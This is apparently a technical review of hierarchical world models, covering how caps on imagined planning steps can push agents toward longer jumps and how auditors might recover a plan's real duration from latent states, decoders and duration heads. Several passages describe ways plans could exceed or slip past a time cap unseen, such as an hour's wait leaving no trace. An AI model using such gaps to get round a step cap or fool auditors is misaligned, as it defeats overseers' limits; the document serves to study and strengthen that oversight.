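Training makes an option less likely to end where its advantage is positive and more likely to end where it is negative. But if the agent always chooses the best option, $V(s)$ is at least as large as $Q(s,o)$, so the advantage is never positive. Training can then only make options more likely to end, so they tend to shrink to single steps.

Harb and colleagues counter this with a *deliberation cost* $\eta$, a penalty the agent receives whenever an option ends. Training now uses $A(s,o)+\eta$, so an option continues unless choosing again is better by more than $\eta$. Longer options incur the penalty less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option that ends after every step incurs a penalty of $\eta$ per step, while one with a 90% chance of continuing incurs about $0.11\eta$.

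Their mathematics starts from something close to a cap. The agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost of its decisions below a limit $k$. Because this problem takes a lot of computation to solve, they replace the limit with a penalty on decisions. However, they count the decisions the agent makes while acting, not imagined steps, since the agent has no world model.

They tested costs from 0 to 0.03 on four Atari games. Without a cost, the termination rate quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step. Higher costs lowered the rate, but the effect varied between games because it depends on the size of the cost relative to the rewards. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, options with a cost lasted a long time and ended mostly at intersections, where the agent can choose between paths.

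| Cost per decision | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In all four games, the score was highest at a cost of 0.02 and lower at 0.03. These scores come from a version that counts only the immediate cost of a decision. A second version, which also counts future costs, gave erratic results. In Asterix, for example, it scored 700 at a cost of 0.01 and 8,700 at 0.025. Small differences in the table may therefore not mean much.

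These experiments show that training can lengthen jumps when each decision carries a penalty. They don't show that a cap would do the same, because a penalty still favours longer jumps once the plan fits within the cap. Suppose a plan in the invented example loses five percentage points for each jump. The ten short jumps then score 90 − 50 = 40, the five medium ones 77 − 25 = 52, and the two long ones 64 − 10 = 54, so the longest jumps win. Under a cap of five and no penalty, the medium jumps would win with 77 against 64, because the planner gains nothing by leaving three of its five jumps unused.

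*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) measured the length of the options directly. Its agents learned to reach random goals in a grid of four rooms, with ten training runs for each kind of cost. Every agent always reached the goal.

| Cost of ending an option | Average length of an option | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
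| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Shrinks as the option lasts longer | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Depends on how much better the option is than its best alternative | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The fixed penalties lengthened options only slightly. When the penalty shrank with duration, an option could avoid it by running longer, and the average length rose to 27 steps. The agents then took more than twice as long to reach the goal as those with no penalty. The results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in path length may be due to chance. But pressure on duration alone can produce options that are too long to be useful.

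Ammoura and colleagues also considered learning the penalty during training. Training to maximise reward minus the penalty would set the penalty to zero, so they had to give it a separate target.

### Options that minimise planning time

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem that is mathematically closer to a step cap, which is to find the smallest set of options that lets *value iteration* finish within a given number of passes. Value iteration computes how good every state is by making repeated passes over all of them. Each pass updates a state's estimate using the estimates of the states the agent can reach from it with one action or option. If all estimates start at zero, then after $N$ passes they reflect the best plans of at most $N$ steps. A limit of $N$ passes is therefore much like a cap of $N$ imagined steps with no terminal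 value function.

The agent's options are all *point options*, each of which starts in one particular state and ends in another. Suppose a corridor is 80 cells long, with the goal at one end. With single moves, value iteration needs 80 passes. One option is enough to cut this to 40 if it starts 41 cells from the goal and leads straight there. From closer cells, the agent can reach the goal in at most 40 moves without the option. From the farthest cell, it takes 40 steps, making 39 moves and then taking the option.

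To finish in 20 passes, it needs three options, starting 21, 41 and 61 cells away. To finish in 10, it needs seven, starting 11, 21, 31 and so on up to 71 cells away. As the limit tightens, the longest option grows from 41 cells to 61 and then 71. The average length stays at 41 because shorter options are added as well.

The restriction to point options matters because, as Jinnai and colleagues note, if any option were allowed, the best one would follow the optimal policy all the way, taking the agent from any cell to the goal in one jump. They assume that the planner knows exactly where each option leads, and they ignore the work needed to find this out. Long jumps therefore have none of the disadvantages they have in a learned world model.

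Finding the smallest set of point options is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. Jinnai and colleagues developed an approximate method, but it takes more computation than solving the original planning problem, so it is useful mainly for judging sets of options found in other ways. They also computed the best options exactly for small grids. In a four-room grid, these options started near the doorways and led to the goal. How long such an option lasts depends largely on the map.

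### What developers find when they compare strides

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares five strides for HWM's coarse model on the longest maze routes.

| Stride | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | 55% | 77% | 78% | 75% |

Someone choosing by score would pick a stride of about 10 or 12, though the differences among the last three scores are small enough to be noise. The developers used 10 in their main tests, and they attribute the slight drop at 14 to less accurate predictions.

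The developers don't report whether the planner used the same number of jumps at every stride. In the main test it started with 47, which would cover 282 primitive steps at a stride of 6 and 658 at a stride of 14. If the number stayed the same, as it would under a step cap, the longer strides may have done better because their plans reached further. If they adjusted it to keep the time span constant, the improvement must have another cause, such as an easier search or less compounding error.

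The number of planned steps is clearer in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025). A *diffusion planner* starts from random noise and refines it into a whole sequence of future states. The sequence isn't strictly a rollout, because the planner produces all the states together, but the number of states plays the same role as the number of steps in a rollout. The paper's planner generates 50 plans, and a second network picks the best. A third network then works out which action leads towards the next state in that plan.

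Lu and colleagues trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models. To measure the effect of each design choice, they changed one part of their best planner at a time, so a longer stride spread the same number of planned states over more time. A plan with their default of 32 states covers 31 primitive steps at a stride of 1 and 465 at a stride of 15.

| Task | Strides | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
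| Robot arm in a kitchen | 1, 2, 4 | 77.5, 81.3, 83.8 |
| Moving a point through a maze | 1, 5, 15, 25 | 142.4, 149.2, 163.6, 160.9 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 1, 5, 15, 25 | 57.8, 29.6, 79.4, 83.2 |

The longest stride scored best in two of the three groups, and the second longest scored best in the other. Lu and colleagues say that jumps let a planner look further ahead with the same number of steps, and they advise developers to try several strides. They wanted better scores, not a way around a safety limit, but a developer working under a step cap could follow the same advice.

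Longer strides didn't help every kind of planner. When Lu and colleagues removed the selection step, so that the agent followed a plan without comparing it with others, a stride of 1 gave the best average in the kitchen (64.5, against 52.0 at a stride of 4) and in the point maze (58.8, against 43.4 at a stride of 25). Presumably looking further ahead helps mainly when the planner can use it to choose between plans. On a separate set of tasks with a robotic hand, strides of 2 and 1 scored almost the same (69.5 and 68.8).

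The walking robot's low score at a stride of 5 also shows that performance does not always rise with the stride. A developer who tested only strides of 1 and 5 with this network design would have concluded that jumps hurt performance. With a different design, the score rose from 40.9 at a stride of 1 to 57.5 at 5 and 81.1 at 15.

The two comparisons show that a longer stride can be better for a given number of planned steps. Neither varied the number of steps along with the stride, so they don't test whether the best stride gets longer when the planner has fewer steps.

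### What keeps jumps short

Long jumps are harder to learn, as Gao and Xu found when they lengthened LeWorldModel's predicted step. Some events are also unpredictable however good the model is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated worlds, an object drifts smoothly but occasionally teleports to a random place. A model can predict its position between teleports, but a longer jump is more likely to include a teleport. With some training methods, short recordings also limit the length of jumps.

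In a hierarchical planner, a longer jump puts the subgoal further away. HWM's fine planner plans 25 primitive steps ahead on Push-T, so it may not find a way to a subgoal 50 steps ahead. The developer can lengthen the rollout, but this brings back some of the compounding error and difficult search that the coarse level was meant to avoid.

Long jumps can also make an agent slow to react. In another test by Ammoura and colleagues, agents had to steer a ball past obstacles, and the goal moved after 250 attempts. Over the next ten attempts, agents whose cost for abandoning a behaviour depended on the value of the alternatives succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost and 15% for those whose cost shrank with duration. Results again varied widely between runs, but the ranking makes sense because once the old behaviour stops working, it loses its advantage over the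 alternatives and the cost of abandoning it disappears.

This disadvantage applies mainly to agents that let an option run until it ends. The coarse jumps of HWM's robot arm can last almost four seconds, but the arm replans after every fine step, so it can respond to a surprise mid-jump. Frequent replanning removes one of the main reasons to keep jumps short.

### An experiment that could settle the question

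None of the works cited here trains a jumpy model under a cap on imagined steps and measures how long its jumps become. A direct test could place goals 40, 80 and 160 primitive steps away in a simulator and compare caps of 2, 5, 10 and 20 jumps with no cap. The routes should include detours, so that an agent can't succeed just by making many short plans toward the goal.

Each route to longer jumps needs its own version of the test:

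- **Training:** the agent learns when its jumps end, from the rewards it earns while planning under the cap.
- **Search:** the model stays the same, and only the number of jumps available to the planner changes.
- **Developers:** the researchers train models with a range of strides and pick the best one separately for each cap.

The main measurement would be the number of primitive steps per jump, counted as the agent carries out its plan in the simulator. The agent's speed should be recorded too, since a search could choose faster movements instead of longer ones. Every condition should get the same total computation, because otherwise planners with fewer jumps would also get less computation. Each condition would need several training runs, given how much the results of Ammoura and colleagues varied.

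If a cap only rules out short jumps, jump length should stay the same until the cap starts to bind, then rise roughly in line with $D/N$, the distance to the goal divided by the cap. For a goal 80 steps away, jumps would have to average at least 16 steps with a cap of five and 40 with a cap of two. Jumps well above this minimum would suggest that the cap favours longer jumps for some other reason, unless uncapped agents choose equally long ones. If jump length didn't change and success fell, the cap would be limiting how much time the plans cover.

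## Reading a plan's time span from its latent states

If a model's settings don't fix the length of its jumps, as with HWM on the robot arm, an auditor can try to work out the length from the plan's predicted latent states. A decoder can turn these states into pictures, and a *probe*, a small model, can read out one chosen quantity, such as the robot's position. Both tools can show where a plan leads, but they show when the robot gets there only if something in the states changes with time in a known way.

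### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, the auditor freezes the world model, encodes recorded images, and adjusts the probe until its outputs match known answers, such as the true positions a simulator can supply. To read durations, the auditor would train the probe to predict the number of primitive steps between two successive latent states, which requires recordings with reliable timestamps.

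A probe can have a low error even if the latent states contain no information about the time span. If most jumps last about 20 steps, a probe that always predicts 20 will look accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore trains a control on shuffled targets and reports each probe's error as a percentage of the control's. At 100%, the probe does no better than the control. For LeWorldModel, the paper also tests a probe that takes three consecutive latent states at once, which matters for quantities like speed.

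Probes can find time-like quantities inside a network. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) applied them to diffusion language models, which write a text by refining it over many rounds. From one token's hidden state, the probes could estimate how far the refinement had progressed, explaining more than half of the variance at every layer. But those probes measured the progress of a computation. The time that passes in a predicted world is a different quantity, which a model may not represent.

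### What H-JEPA's coarse states leave out

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on every level of four-level H-JEPA models. They divided each probe's squared error by the variance of the quantity, so 0 means perfect recovery and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. In AntMaze, the position of the four-legged robot stayed easy to recover at every level, but its body state, 27 numbers that include the positions and velocities of its joints, became harder to recover at higher levels. In the four-room world, the position of the drifting object that sometimes teleports also became harder to recover at higher levels, while the agent's own position stayed recoverable.

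In a typical AntMaze recording, the ant's position varied on a time scale of about 175 primitive steps, and its body state on a time scale of about 20. Level 2 lost the fast-changing quantities in the three environments where they changed at least three times as fast as the slow ones. In Push-T, the cube task and the DROID recordings, they changed less than twice as fast, and level 2 lost little.

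None of these probes looked for elapsed time, but the results suggest it could be hard to recover from some latent states. An auditor could measure time by counting a walking robot's strides, but not from a coarse latent state that drops the posture of the legs. Even if the fourth level kept the posture, each prediction there covers 40 primitive steps, about two leg cycles, so the legs could look the same at the start and end of a jump. This is an inference. Slower changes that also track time, such as a draining battery, would probably survive at the coarse levels. Zhang and colleagues also point out that fast motion can remain predictable if it is periodic.

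H-JEPA currently uses fixed strides, so an auditor can work out how much time a plan covers without relying on its latent states. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the upper levels on segments of varying duration in future, because this might produce better subgoals. The auditor could then no longer use the stride, and the coarse states might also have lost the fastest-changing features that indicate elapsed time.

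Zhang and colleagues also fitted their probes to encodings of real frames. A plan consists of predicted states, so the same probes may be less accurate on a plan.

### Decoded pictures and arrival times

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for two of LeWorldModel's tasks to view the states their planner predicted. The decoders differed greatly in quality.

| Task | Decoder's mean squared error | Error if it always showed the average image | Ratio |
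|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 |
| Push-T, new frames | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 3.7 |

The Two-Room pictures nearly match the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.9991 (1 means identical). The Push-T pictures show roughly where the block is, but they are blurry. Bansal and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence about the world model, because the decoder causes the blur. Zhang and colleagues say the same about the pictures decoded from their DROID plans, which get blurrier along the rollout.

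Bansal and colleagues separate the decoder's errors from the world model's by comparing three pictures: the real frame, the real frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. They attribute differences between the first two to the decoder and any between the second and third to the world model. In one Two-Room example, the first two matched throughout, but the imagined agent got stuck at the dividing wall while the real one went through the doorway. An auditor who saw only the imagined frames might have concluded that the plan included a long wait.

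Pictures of the end of a plan don't show when the agent arrives. Bansal and colleagues compare two plans for a Push-T goal one block (five primitive steps) away. The table gives the predicted distance to the goal after each block.

| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

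The last state is equally close to the goal in both plans, although one takes 5 primitive steps and the other takes 25. This difference can affect whether a planner succeeds. When Bansal and colleagues trained their planner only on the final distance and let it replan after every block, it kept postponing its arrival and succeeded in 52% of trials. Training it to arrive on time raised the success rate to 94%.

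An auditor who decoded all five states could tell the plans apart. To work out the time of each arrival, the auditor would also need to know from the settings that a block lasts five primitive steps.

### Reading actions back from predicted states

A decoded plan can also look convincing but fail. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed a planner's current best plan after every round of its search. On the Wall task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The longer search had found action sequences that scored well because of the model's errors. For all but one of these failing plans, the last predicted state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

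The remedy is a *round-trip check*. A small network estimates the actions that lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match the estimate. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

The most useful result for an auditor is that the network could not recover individual actions. Each prediction covers a block of five primitive actions. On Two-Room, the network recovered their sum almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering the average), but its $R^2$ for the individual actions was −0.04. A network more than twenty times as large improved this by at most 0.02.

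Many action sequences join the same two states. An agent that moves one unit to the right five times ends up in the same place as one that moves five units and then stands still for four steps. If $a$ is the true block of $k$ actions and $\tilde g$ is the network's estimate, the error splits into two parts:

$$\|\tilde g - a\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{k}\,\|s(\tilde g)-s(a)\|^2 + \|\tilde g^{\perp}-a^{\perp}\|^2.$$

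Here $s$ is the sum of the actions in a block, and $\perp$ marks how each action differs from the block's average. Training can reduce the first part to zero but not the second, because the two states contain no information about how the movement was spread over the block. Tian and colleagues therefore compare only the sums.

The same ambiguity affects duration, although Tian and colleagues had no need to estimate it, since their blocks always contain five actions. Suppose an auditor doesn't know $k$ and reads back a sum of 10 units. The agent may have taken five actions of 2 units, or fifty of 0.2, or five of 2 followed by an hour of standing still. Waiting adds nothing to the sum. If no single action can exceed $a_{\max}$, the auditor can calculate a minimum,

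$$k \ge \frac{|s|}{a_{\max}},$$

but no maximum.

This reasoning fits tasks in which actions add up, such as moving a point around a room. When momentum matters, the timing of the actions affects where things end up, so the states may contain more information about that timing.

### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

Even if a probe found elapsed time in a latent state, the model might not use it to make later predictions. An auditor could test this by changing the encoded time and checking whether the rest of the rollout changes accordingly.

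Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, ran this kind of test on three world models and three simulated tasks. They edited a model's internal activity during one prediction, let it make eight more predictions without further edits, and compared the result with an unedited rollout that used the same actions and random noise. As a reference, they replaced the activity with what the model would have computed from the real observation. In one example from CoinRun, a platform game, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72% to 96%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70%, compared with 61% in the unedited rollout.

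The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, though in five of them the benefit shrank as the rollout went on. Edits derived from probes were much weaker and less consistent, so a probe that can read a quantity doesn't necessarily show how to change it. In Crafter, a survival game, one such edit improved later predictions by 2.1 percentage points in the STORM model but by only 0.2 in DIAMOND, where a variant made them 1.1 points worse. In DIAMOND, the reference edit improved them by 10.8 points.

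Yao and colleagues also found that the effects of their edits persisted mainly through the newest generated frame in DIAMOND, through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and through both in STORM. An auditor looking for a representation of elapsed time in a model like DreamerV3 should therefore probe its memory as well as decode its pictures. The edits targeted terrain, objects and body positions. A test for elapsed time could move the suspected time representation forward by an hour and check whether, for example, the predicted battery level falls.

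### The right path at the wrong speed

Some tests of world models ignore timing. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of a world model called TD-MPC2 on a simulated pendulum and measured the *Fréchet distance* between predicted and true paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

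Suppose a motor turns an arm by 40 degrees, and a model predicts that it starts two steps late.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| Predicted angle | 0° | 0° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |

At steps 2 to 4 the prediction is off by 20 degrees, but the Fréchet distance is zero because both paths pass through the same angles in the same order.

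Over 10 steps, the trained models scored significantly better than simple alternatives, such as copying the most similar recording, under six of the seven training set-ups, but over 25 steps they did so under none. The 10-step result is evidence only about the path. Francisco and colleagues also changed the models' latent states and compared the predicted effect with the simulator's. Under every set-up, the average error at both 10 and 25 steps was larger than if the models had predicted no effect. The researchers note that their method could have missed dynamics that the models represent in a more complicated form.

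Zhang and colleagues use the same distance to score H-JEPA's plans on the DROID recordings. A plan that paused and then caught up could score as well as the expert's, so an auditor checking timing has to compare the plan's states with the expert's at the same moments.

### An hour's wait that leaves no trace

Suppose the office robot has two plans of five jumps each. The first plan takes five minutes. In the second, the robot waits outside the loading bay for an hour before going in, so one jump lasts 14,400 primitive steps longer. Both plans decode into the same five pictures because the corridor looks the same before and after the wait.

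A sharper decoder would not help if the latent states are also identical, because any probe that reads them must give the same output for both plans. If the probe were trained on equal numbers of five-minute and 65-minute trips to minimize squared error, it would predict 35 minutes for both and be off by 30 minutes each time. Latent states can easily be identical when the encoder processes one image at a time. The same view of the corridor then gives the same latent state at noon and at one o'clock, and the predictor learns to reproduce that state.

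A model with a memory might distinguish the plans. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. The agent kept time even when the video was blank, because the activity in its memory rose and fell every four steps. A probe could read this rhythm even though all the frames are identical. But the rhythm shows only the position within a cycle. An hour is exactly 3,600 four-step cycles, so the rhythm would be at the same point after the wait as before it.

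A counter that worked for an hour would do better, because it would distinguish the two plans. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) rewarded an agent for reproducing the interval between two signals, which lasted 10 to 100 frames. Activity in the agent's memory climbed during the interval, then fell at a similar rate until it was time to act. However, both of these agents were rewarded for keeping time. Counting would not improve the predictions of a world model that only has to predict the next view of an empty corridor.

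The wait could also show up in HWM's macro-actions, since a long run of "stand still" commands might affect the encoded vector. An auditor should therefore probe the macro-actions as well as the states.

### When elapsed time can be recovered

One solution is to have a clock in the observations, such as a wall clock or a battery display in view of the camera. The latent state has to retain the reading, and the decoder or probe has to be able to recover it. The clock also must not repeat within the plan. A wall clock with hands, for example, looks the same after one hour as after thirteen. If jumps vary in length, the model can predict the reading correctly only if it has information about the jump's length. Otherwise, it may return a blur or an average time.

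An agent can use its own body to keep track of time. Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent without a memory, which learned the timing task, though less accurately than the agent with one. It moved its gaze along a fixed path, and its position on the path showed how much time had passed.

If the agent's maximum speed is known, a predicted distance gives a minimum duration. In Zhang and colleagues' four-room world, the agent moves 2.5 pixels per primitive step, so a predicted move of 200 pixels takes at least 80 steps. An auditor can use this minimum to show that a plan exceeds a time limit, but not that it stays within one, because the agent may wait or take a detour. The predicted distance must also be accurate. Tian and colleagues traced many of the failures on Wall to faulty position labels, from which the model had learned to predict that an action moves the agent half as far as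 it really does. Dividing that model's predicted distances by the agent's real speed would give half the true time.

*The Pulse of Motion* (2026) presents a network that estimates an ordinary video's real frame rate from how things move. It also finds that leading video generators fail to keep the speed of motion consistent. A network like this needs visible motion between frames, which five pictures taken minutes apart don't provide.

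With a fixed stride, the number of predicted states gives the plan's time span even when the pictures look alike. At a stride of 80 primitive steps, the hour outside the loading bay would add 180 predicted states to the plan. A speed limit can then help check the stated stride. At H-JEPA's fourth level, one prediction covers 40 primitive steps, in which the four-room agent can move at most 100 pixels. If the decoded agent moves 150 pixels in one prediction, either the stated stride or the prediction is wrong.

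Without a clock or a fixed stride, the auditor must either use a model that predicts how long its jumps take or run the plan and count the steps.

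## Models that predict how long their own steps take

A *duration head* is an extra output trained to predict how many primitive steps a jump takes. For the office robot, it might output 320 for the walk to the stairs and 200 for the way down. THICK has an output of this kind, and developers could add one to most jumpy models. An auditor would then have a predicted duration for each jump, but it could be wrong.

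### Training a duration head from recordings

For every jump in a recording, the training program subtracts the start time from the end time to get the true duration $k$. The head takes the latent state $z$ at the start and the macro-action or subgoal $l$, and training minimizes the squared error $(\hat k(z,l)-k)^2$. To estimate how long a plan takes, the planner applies the head at every predicted state and adds up the results:

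$$\hat D = \hat k(z_1,l_1)+\hat k(\hat z_2,l_2)+\dots+\hat k(\hat z_n,l_n).$$

A head that predicts how long each step takes would suit HWM's robot arm, because the training program picks the waypoints and can look up the time between them. If the head were trained on the mislabeled DROID files, though, it would predict a quarter of the real time.

After $z_1$, the head's inputs are predicted states, so errors in the world model also affect the predicted durations. Consistent errors don't cancel out over a plan. If the head underestimates the duration of every jump by 10%, it underestimates the duration of the whole plan by 10%.

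### Planners that use the duration

The standard option model hides the duration of a jump inside a discounted sum. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, study agents that have no discount factor and instead maximize their average reward per primitive step. Their option model therefore has a separate *duration part*, the expected duration $\ell(s,o)$ of option $o$ from state $s$:

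$$\ell(s,o) = 1+\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta(S',o))\,\ell(S',o)\big].$$

The option takes one step to reach the next state $S'$. It ends there with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the agent adds the expected remaining duration from $S'$ to that one step. The agent can learn these expected durations from single steps, without waiting for an option to finish. Wan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true averages if the agent stores a separate number for every state and option, which a neural network does not do.

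The planner treats time as a cost. If $R$ is the total reward during the option and $\bar r$ is the agent's average reward per step, the value of the option is

$$q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\bar r\,\ell(s,o)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{o'}q(S',o')\big].$$

If the robot normally earns 0.01 per step by delivering parcels, it loses 2 by waiting 200 steps. Only the average duration matters here, because the loss is proportional to time.

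Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the discount factor but replaces the full distribution of durations with its average, $\mu$. In this *expected-length model*, the entry for ending in state $s'$ is $\gamma^{\mu}\,p(s'\mid s,o)$, where $p$ is the undiscounted probability of ending there. The model is much easier to learn because the agent needs only the start, end, reward and duration of each run. In one example, an option takes two steps half the time and longer otherwise, and the model uses five steps for every run. Abel proves a limit on the resulting error for tasks with a single rewarded goal, and this limit gets looser as durations vary more.

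Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, train a network to predict a reward and a discount for each option. The planner multiplies the value of the next state by this discount $\hat\gamma$, and an auditor can convert it into a number of steps:

$$\hat k=\frac{\ln\hat\gamma}{\ln\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, a predicted discount of 0.904 means 10 steps. This conversion works because the network learns its discounts from recorded durations, unlike the Predictron, whose internal discounts aren't trained against their own target. Oh and colleagues compare the logarithms of the predicted and true discounts, which is equivalent to using a squared error in steps. In their Atari tests, every option lasted ten frames, so they fixed the discount instead of having the network predict it.

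### A jump that takes 10 steps or 200

Suppose a door on the robot's route is unlocked half the time. Getting through takes 10 steps if it is unlocked and 200 if someone has to come and unlock it. A duration head trained on squared error will predict 105 steps, which is wrong by 95 steps every time. The jump seems acceptable under a cap of 120 steps, but half the runs exceed the cap.

A cap needs a high quantile instead, such as the duration that 95% of runs stay within, which is 200 steps here. A developer can train the head to predict the quantile $q$ by replacing the squared error with

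$$\max\big(q\,(k-\hat k),\;(1-q)(\hat k-k)\big).$$

With $q=0.95$, predicting too few steps costs 19 times as much as predicting too many by the same amount.

Quantiles are harder to add up than averages. The table shows a plan with five such doors, first when each is locked or unlocked independently, then when all five are either locked or unlocked together.

| | One door | Five independent doors | Five doors locked together |
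|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 105 | 525 | 525 |
| 95% quantile | 200 | 810 | 1,000 |

Adding the five 95% quantiles gives 1,000 steps, which is too high for the independent doors. In other cases the sum is far too low. If each door took 10 steps in 96% of runs and 10,000 in the rest, its 95% quantile would be 10 and the sum would be 50, but five independent doors would have an 18% chance of at least one 10,000-step wait. A safe rule is to divide the permitted risk among the jumps. If each of the five jumps stays within its own 99% quantile in 99% of runs, the total exceeds the sum of those quantiles in at most 5% of runs, even if the durations are related.

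The average number of steps can also mislead the planner. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward behind the door keeps 52% of its weight on average, because the quick runs are discounted so little. The expected-length model gives it only 35% ($0.99^{105}$), as would a value prediction network that had learned the average number of steps. If the network had learned the average discount, the conversion formula would give 65 steps instead of 105, so an auditor has to know which error the developer minimized in training.

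Predicting the whole distribution of step counts avoids much of this. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent called Skipper that plans routes through imagined checkpoints. For each pair of checkpoints, Skipper predicts a histogram of the number of steps between them and converts it into a discount for planning. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar histogram to compute the probability that an agent reaches a subgoal within a given number of steps, which an auditor with a time limit needs to know.

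But the histogram has to extend beyond the limit. In the 2024 experiments it had 16 bins, so it couldn't distinguish a subgoal 200 steps away from one the agent would never reach.

### The shortest time and the time this plan takes

Some networks predict how quickly an agent could get from one state to another. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, give an agent a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches its goal, so predicting the best achievable total reward amounts to predicting the shortest expected time in steps. Their planner links remembered observations into a map, uses the predicted times as distances, and searches for the shortest route. In a simulated house, the agent reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away.

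An audit can use the shortest time only as a lower bound on the actual time. A robot that could reach the stairs in 320 steps may take 800 because its policy stops for everyone it meets. The two times differ most when a plan includes waiting. The shortest time for the hour's wait outside the loading bay is zero, because the robot ends up where it started.

The head should therefore predict the time under the policy that will carry out the jump, as Skipper's does. Eysenbach and colleagues compared their distances with those from an earlier method, which learned how far apart states are for an agent moving at random. Their own distances better predicted which goals the agent would reach.

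A *time-prediction network* takes two observations and estimates the time between them. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023), in *Time-Myopic Go-Explore*, train one on recorded play from Atari games, to help an agent recognize when it has reached somewhere new. If $z$ and $z'$ are the encodings of the two observations and $f$ is a trained network, the estimate is

$$\hat k = L\,\big(1-e^{-\max(f(z'-z),\,0)}\big).$$

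The order of the observations matters, since jumping off a cliff is quicker than climbing it. The estimate is capped at $L$, which was 20 steps in the tests, because the agent only needs to know that a state is far away, not how far.

These choices are sensible for exploration but bad for measuring how long a plan takes. If identical images occur at different times in a recording, training uses the shorter delay. The estimate also depends only on $z'-z$, so it is the same for every wait that leaves the view unchanged. A duration head that also receives the macro-action might distinguish such waits.

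### Ranking durations instead of predicting them

Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, avoid predicting durations, which they consider brittle. Their system, LMTA, plans over subgoals that take varying numbers of steps, in tasks such as choosing whom to contact to spread a message through a network. Training makes the distance between latent states reflect time in three ways:

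- It penalizes consecutive primitive states that are more than a small distance $\kappa$ apart.
- It pushes the predicted end of a jump at least a learned margin $m$ away from the start.
- It gives each jump a score $\sigma$, the distance covered plus the margin, and trains the scores to rank jumps by how long they really took.

For two recorded jumps $i$ and $j$, the ranking loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1-Y(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)\big),$$

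where $Y$ is 1 if jump $i$ took longer, −1 if jump $j$ did, and 0 if they took equally long. The loss disappears once the longer jump's score is higher by at least 1.

The ranking seems to help the planner. In a route-planning task, adding the time-related training with a single fixed margin raised the average reward from 22.8 to 28.6, and learning a margin for each subgoal raised it to 31.6.

An auditor can't add up the scores to get a time span, because a ranking loss doesn't depend on how much longer one jump takes than another. Jumps of 10 and 20 steps produce the same loss as jumps of 10 and 2,000. Distances in the latent space do give a minimum duration. If no primitive step moves more than $\kappa$ and a jump moves at least $m$, the jump takes at least $m/\kappa$ steps. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for average durations. But LMTA scales all latent states to length 1,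 so no two are more than 2 apart. If $\kappa$ were 0.05, this minimum could never exceed 40 steps, however many steps the jump takes.

LMTA's budgets are more useful for an auditor. The system gives each subgoal a maximum number of primitive steps, and the total budget limits the combined duration of all the jumps. The planner discounts once per subgoal, however long the subgoal takes, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

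### When the predictions can be trusted

A duration head is more likely to stay accurate if the planner depends on it. In the average-reward planner, a badly wrong duration leads to bad choices, so the developer has a reason to fix it. HWM scores plans only by their distance from the goal, so a duration head added for auditors would have no effect on behaviour, and its errors might go unnoticed. An auditor can test whether a planner depends on its duration head by doubling one jump's predicted duration and seeing whether the planner ever changes its choice. Even if the planner does depend on the head, good performance may show only that the average durations are about right, not the high quantiles that a cap needs.

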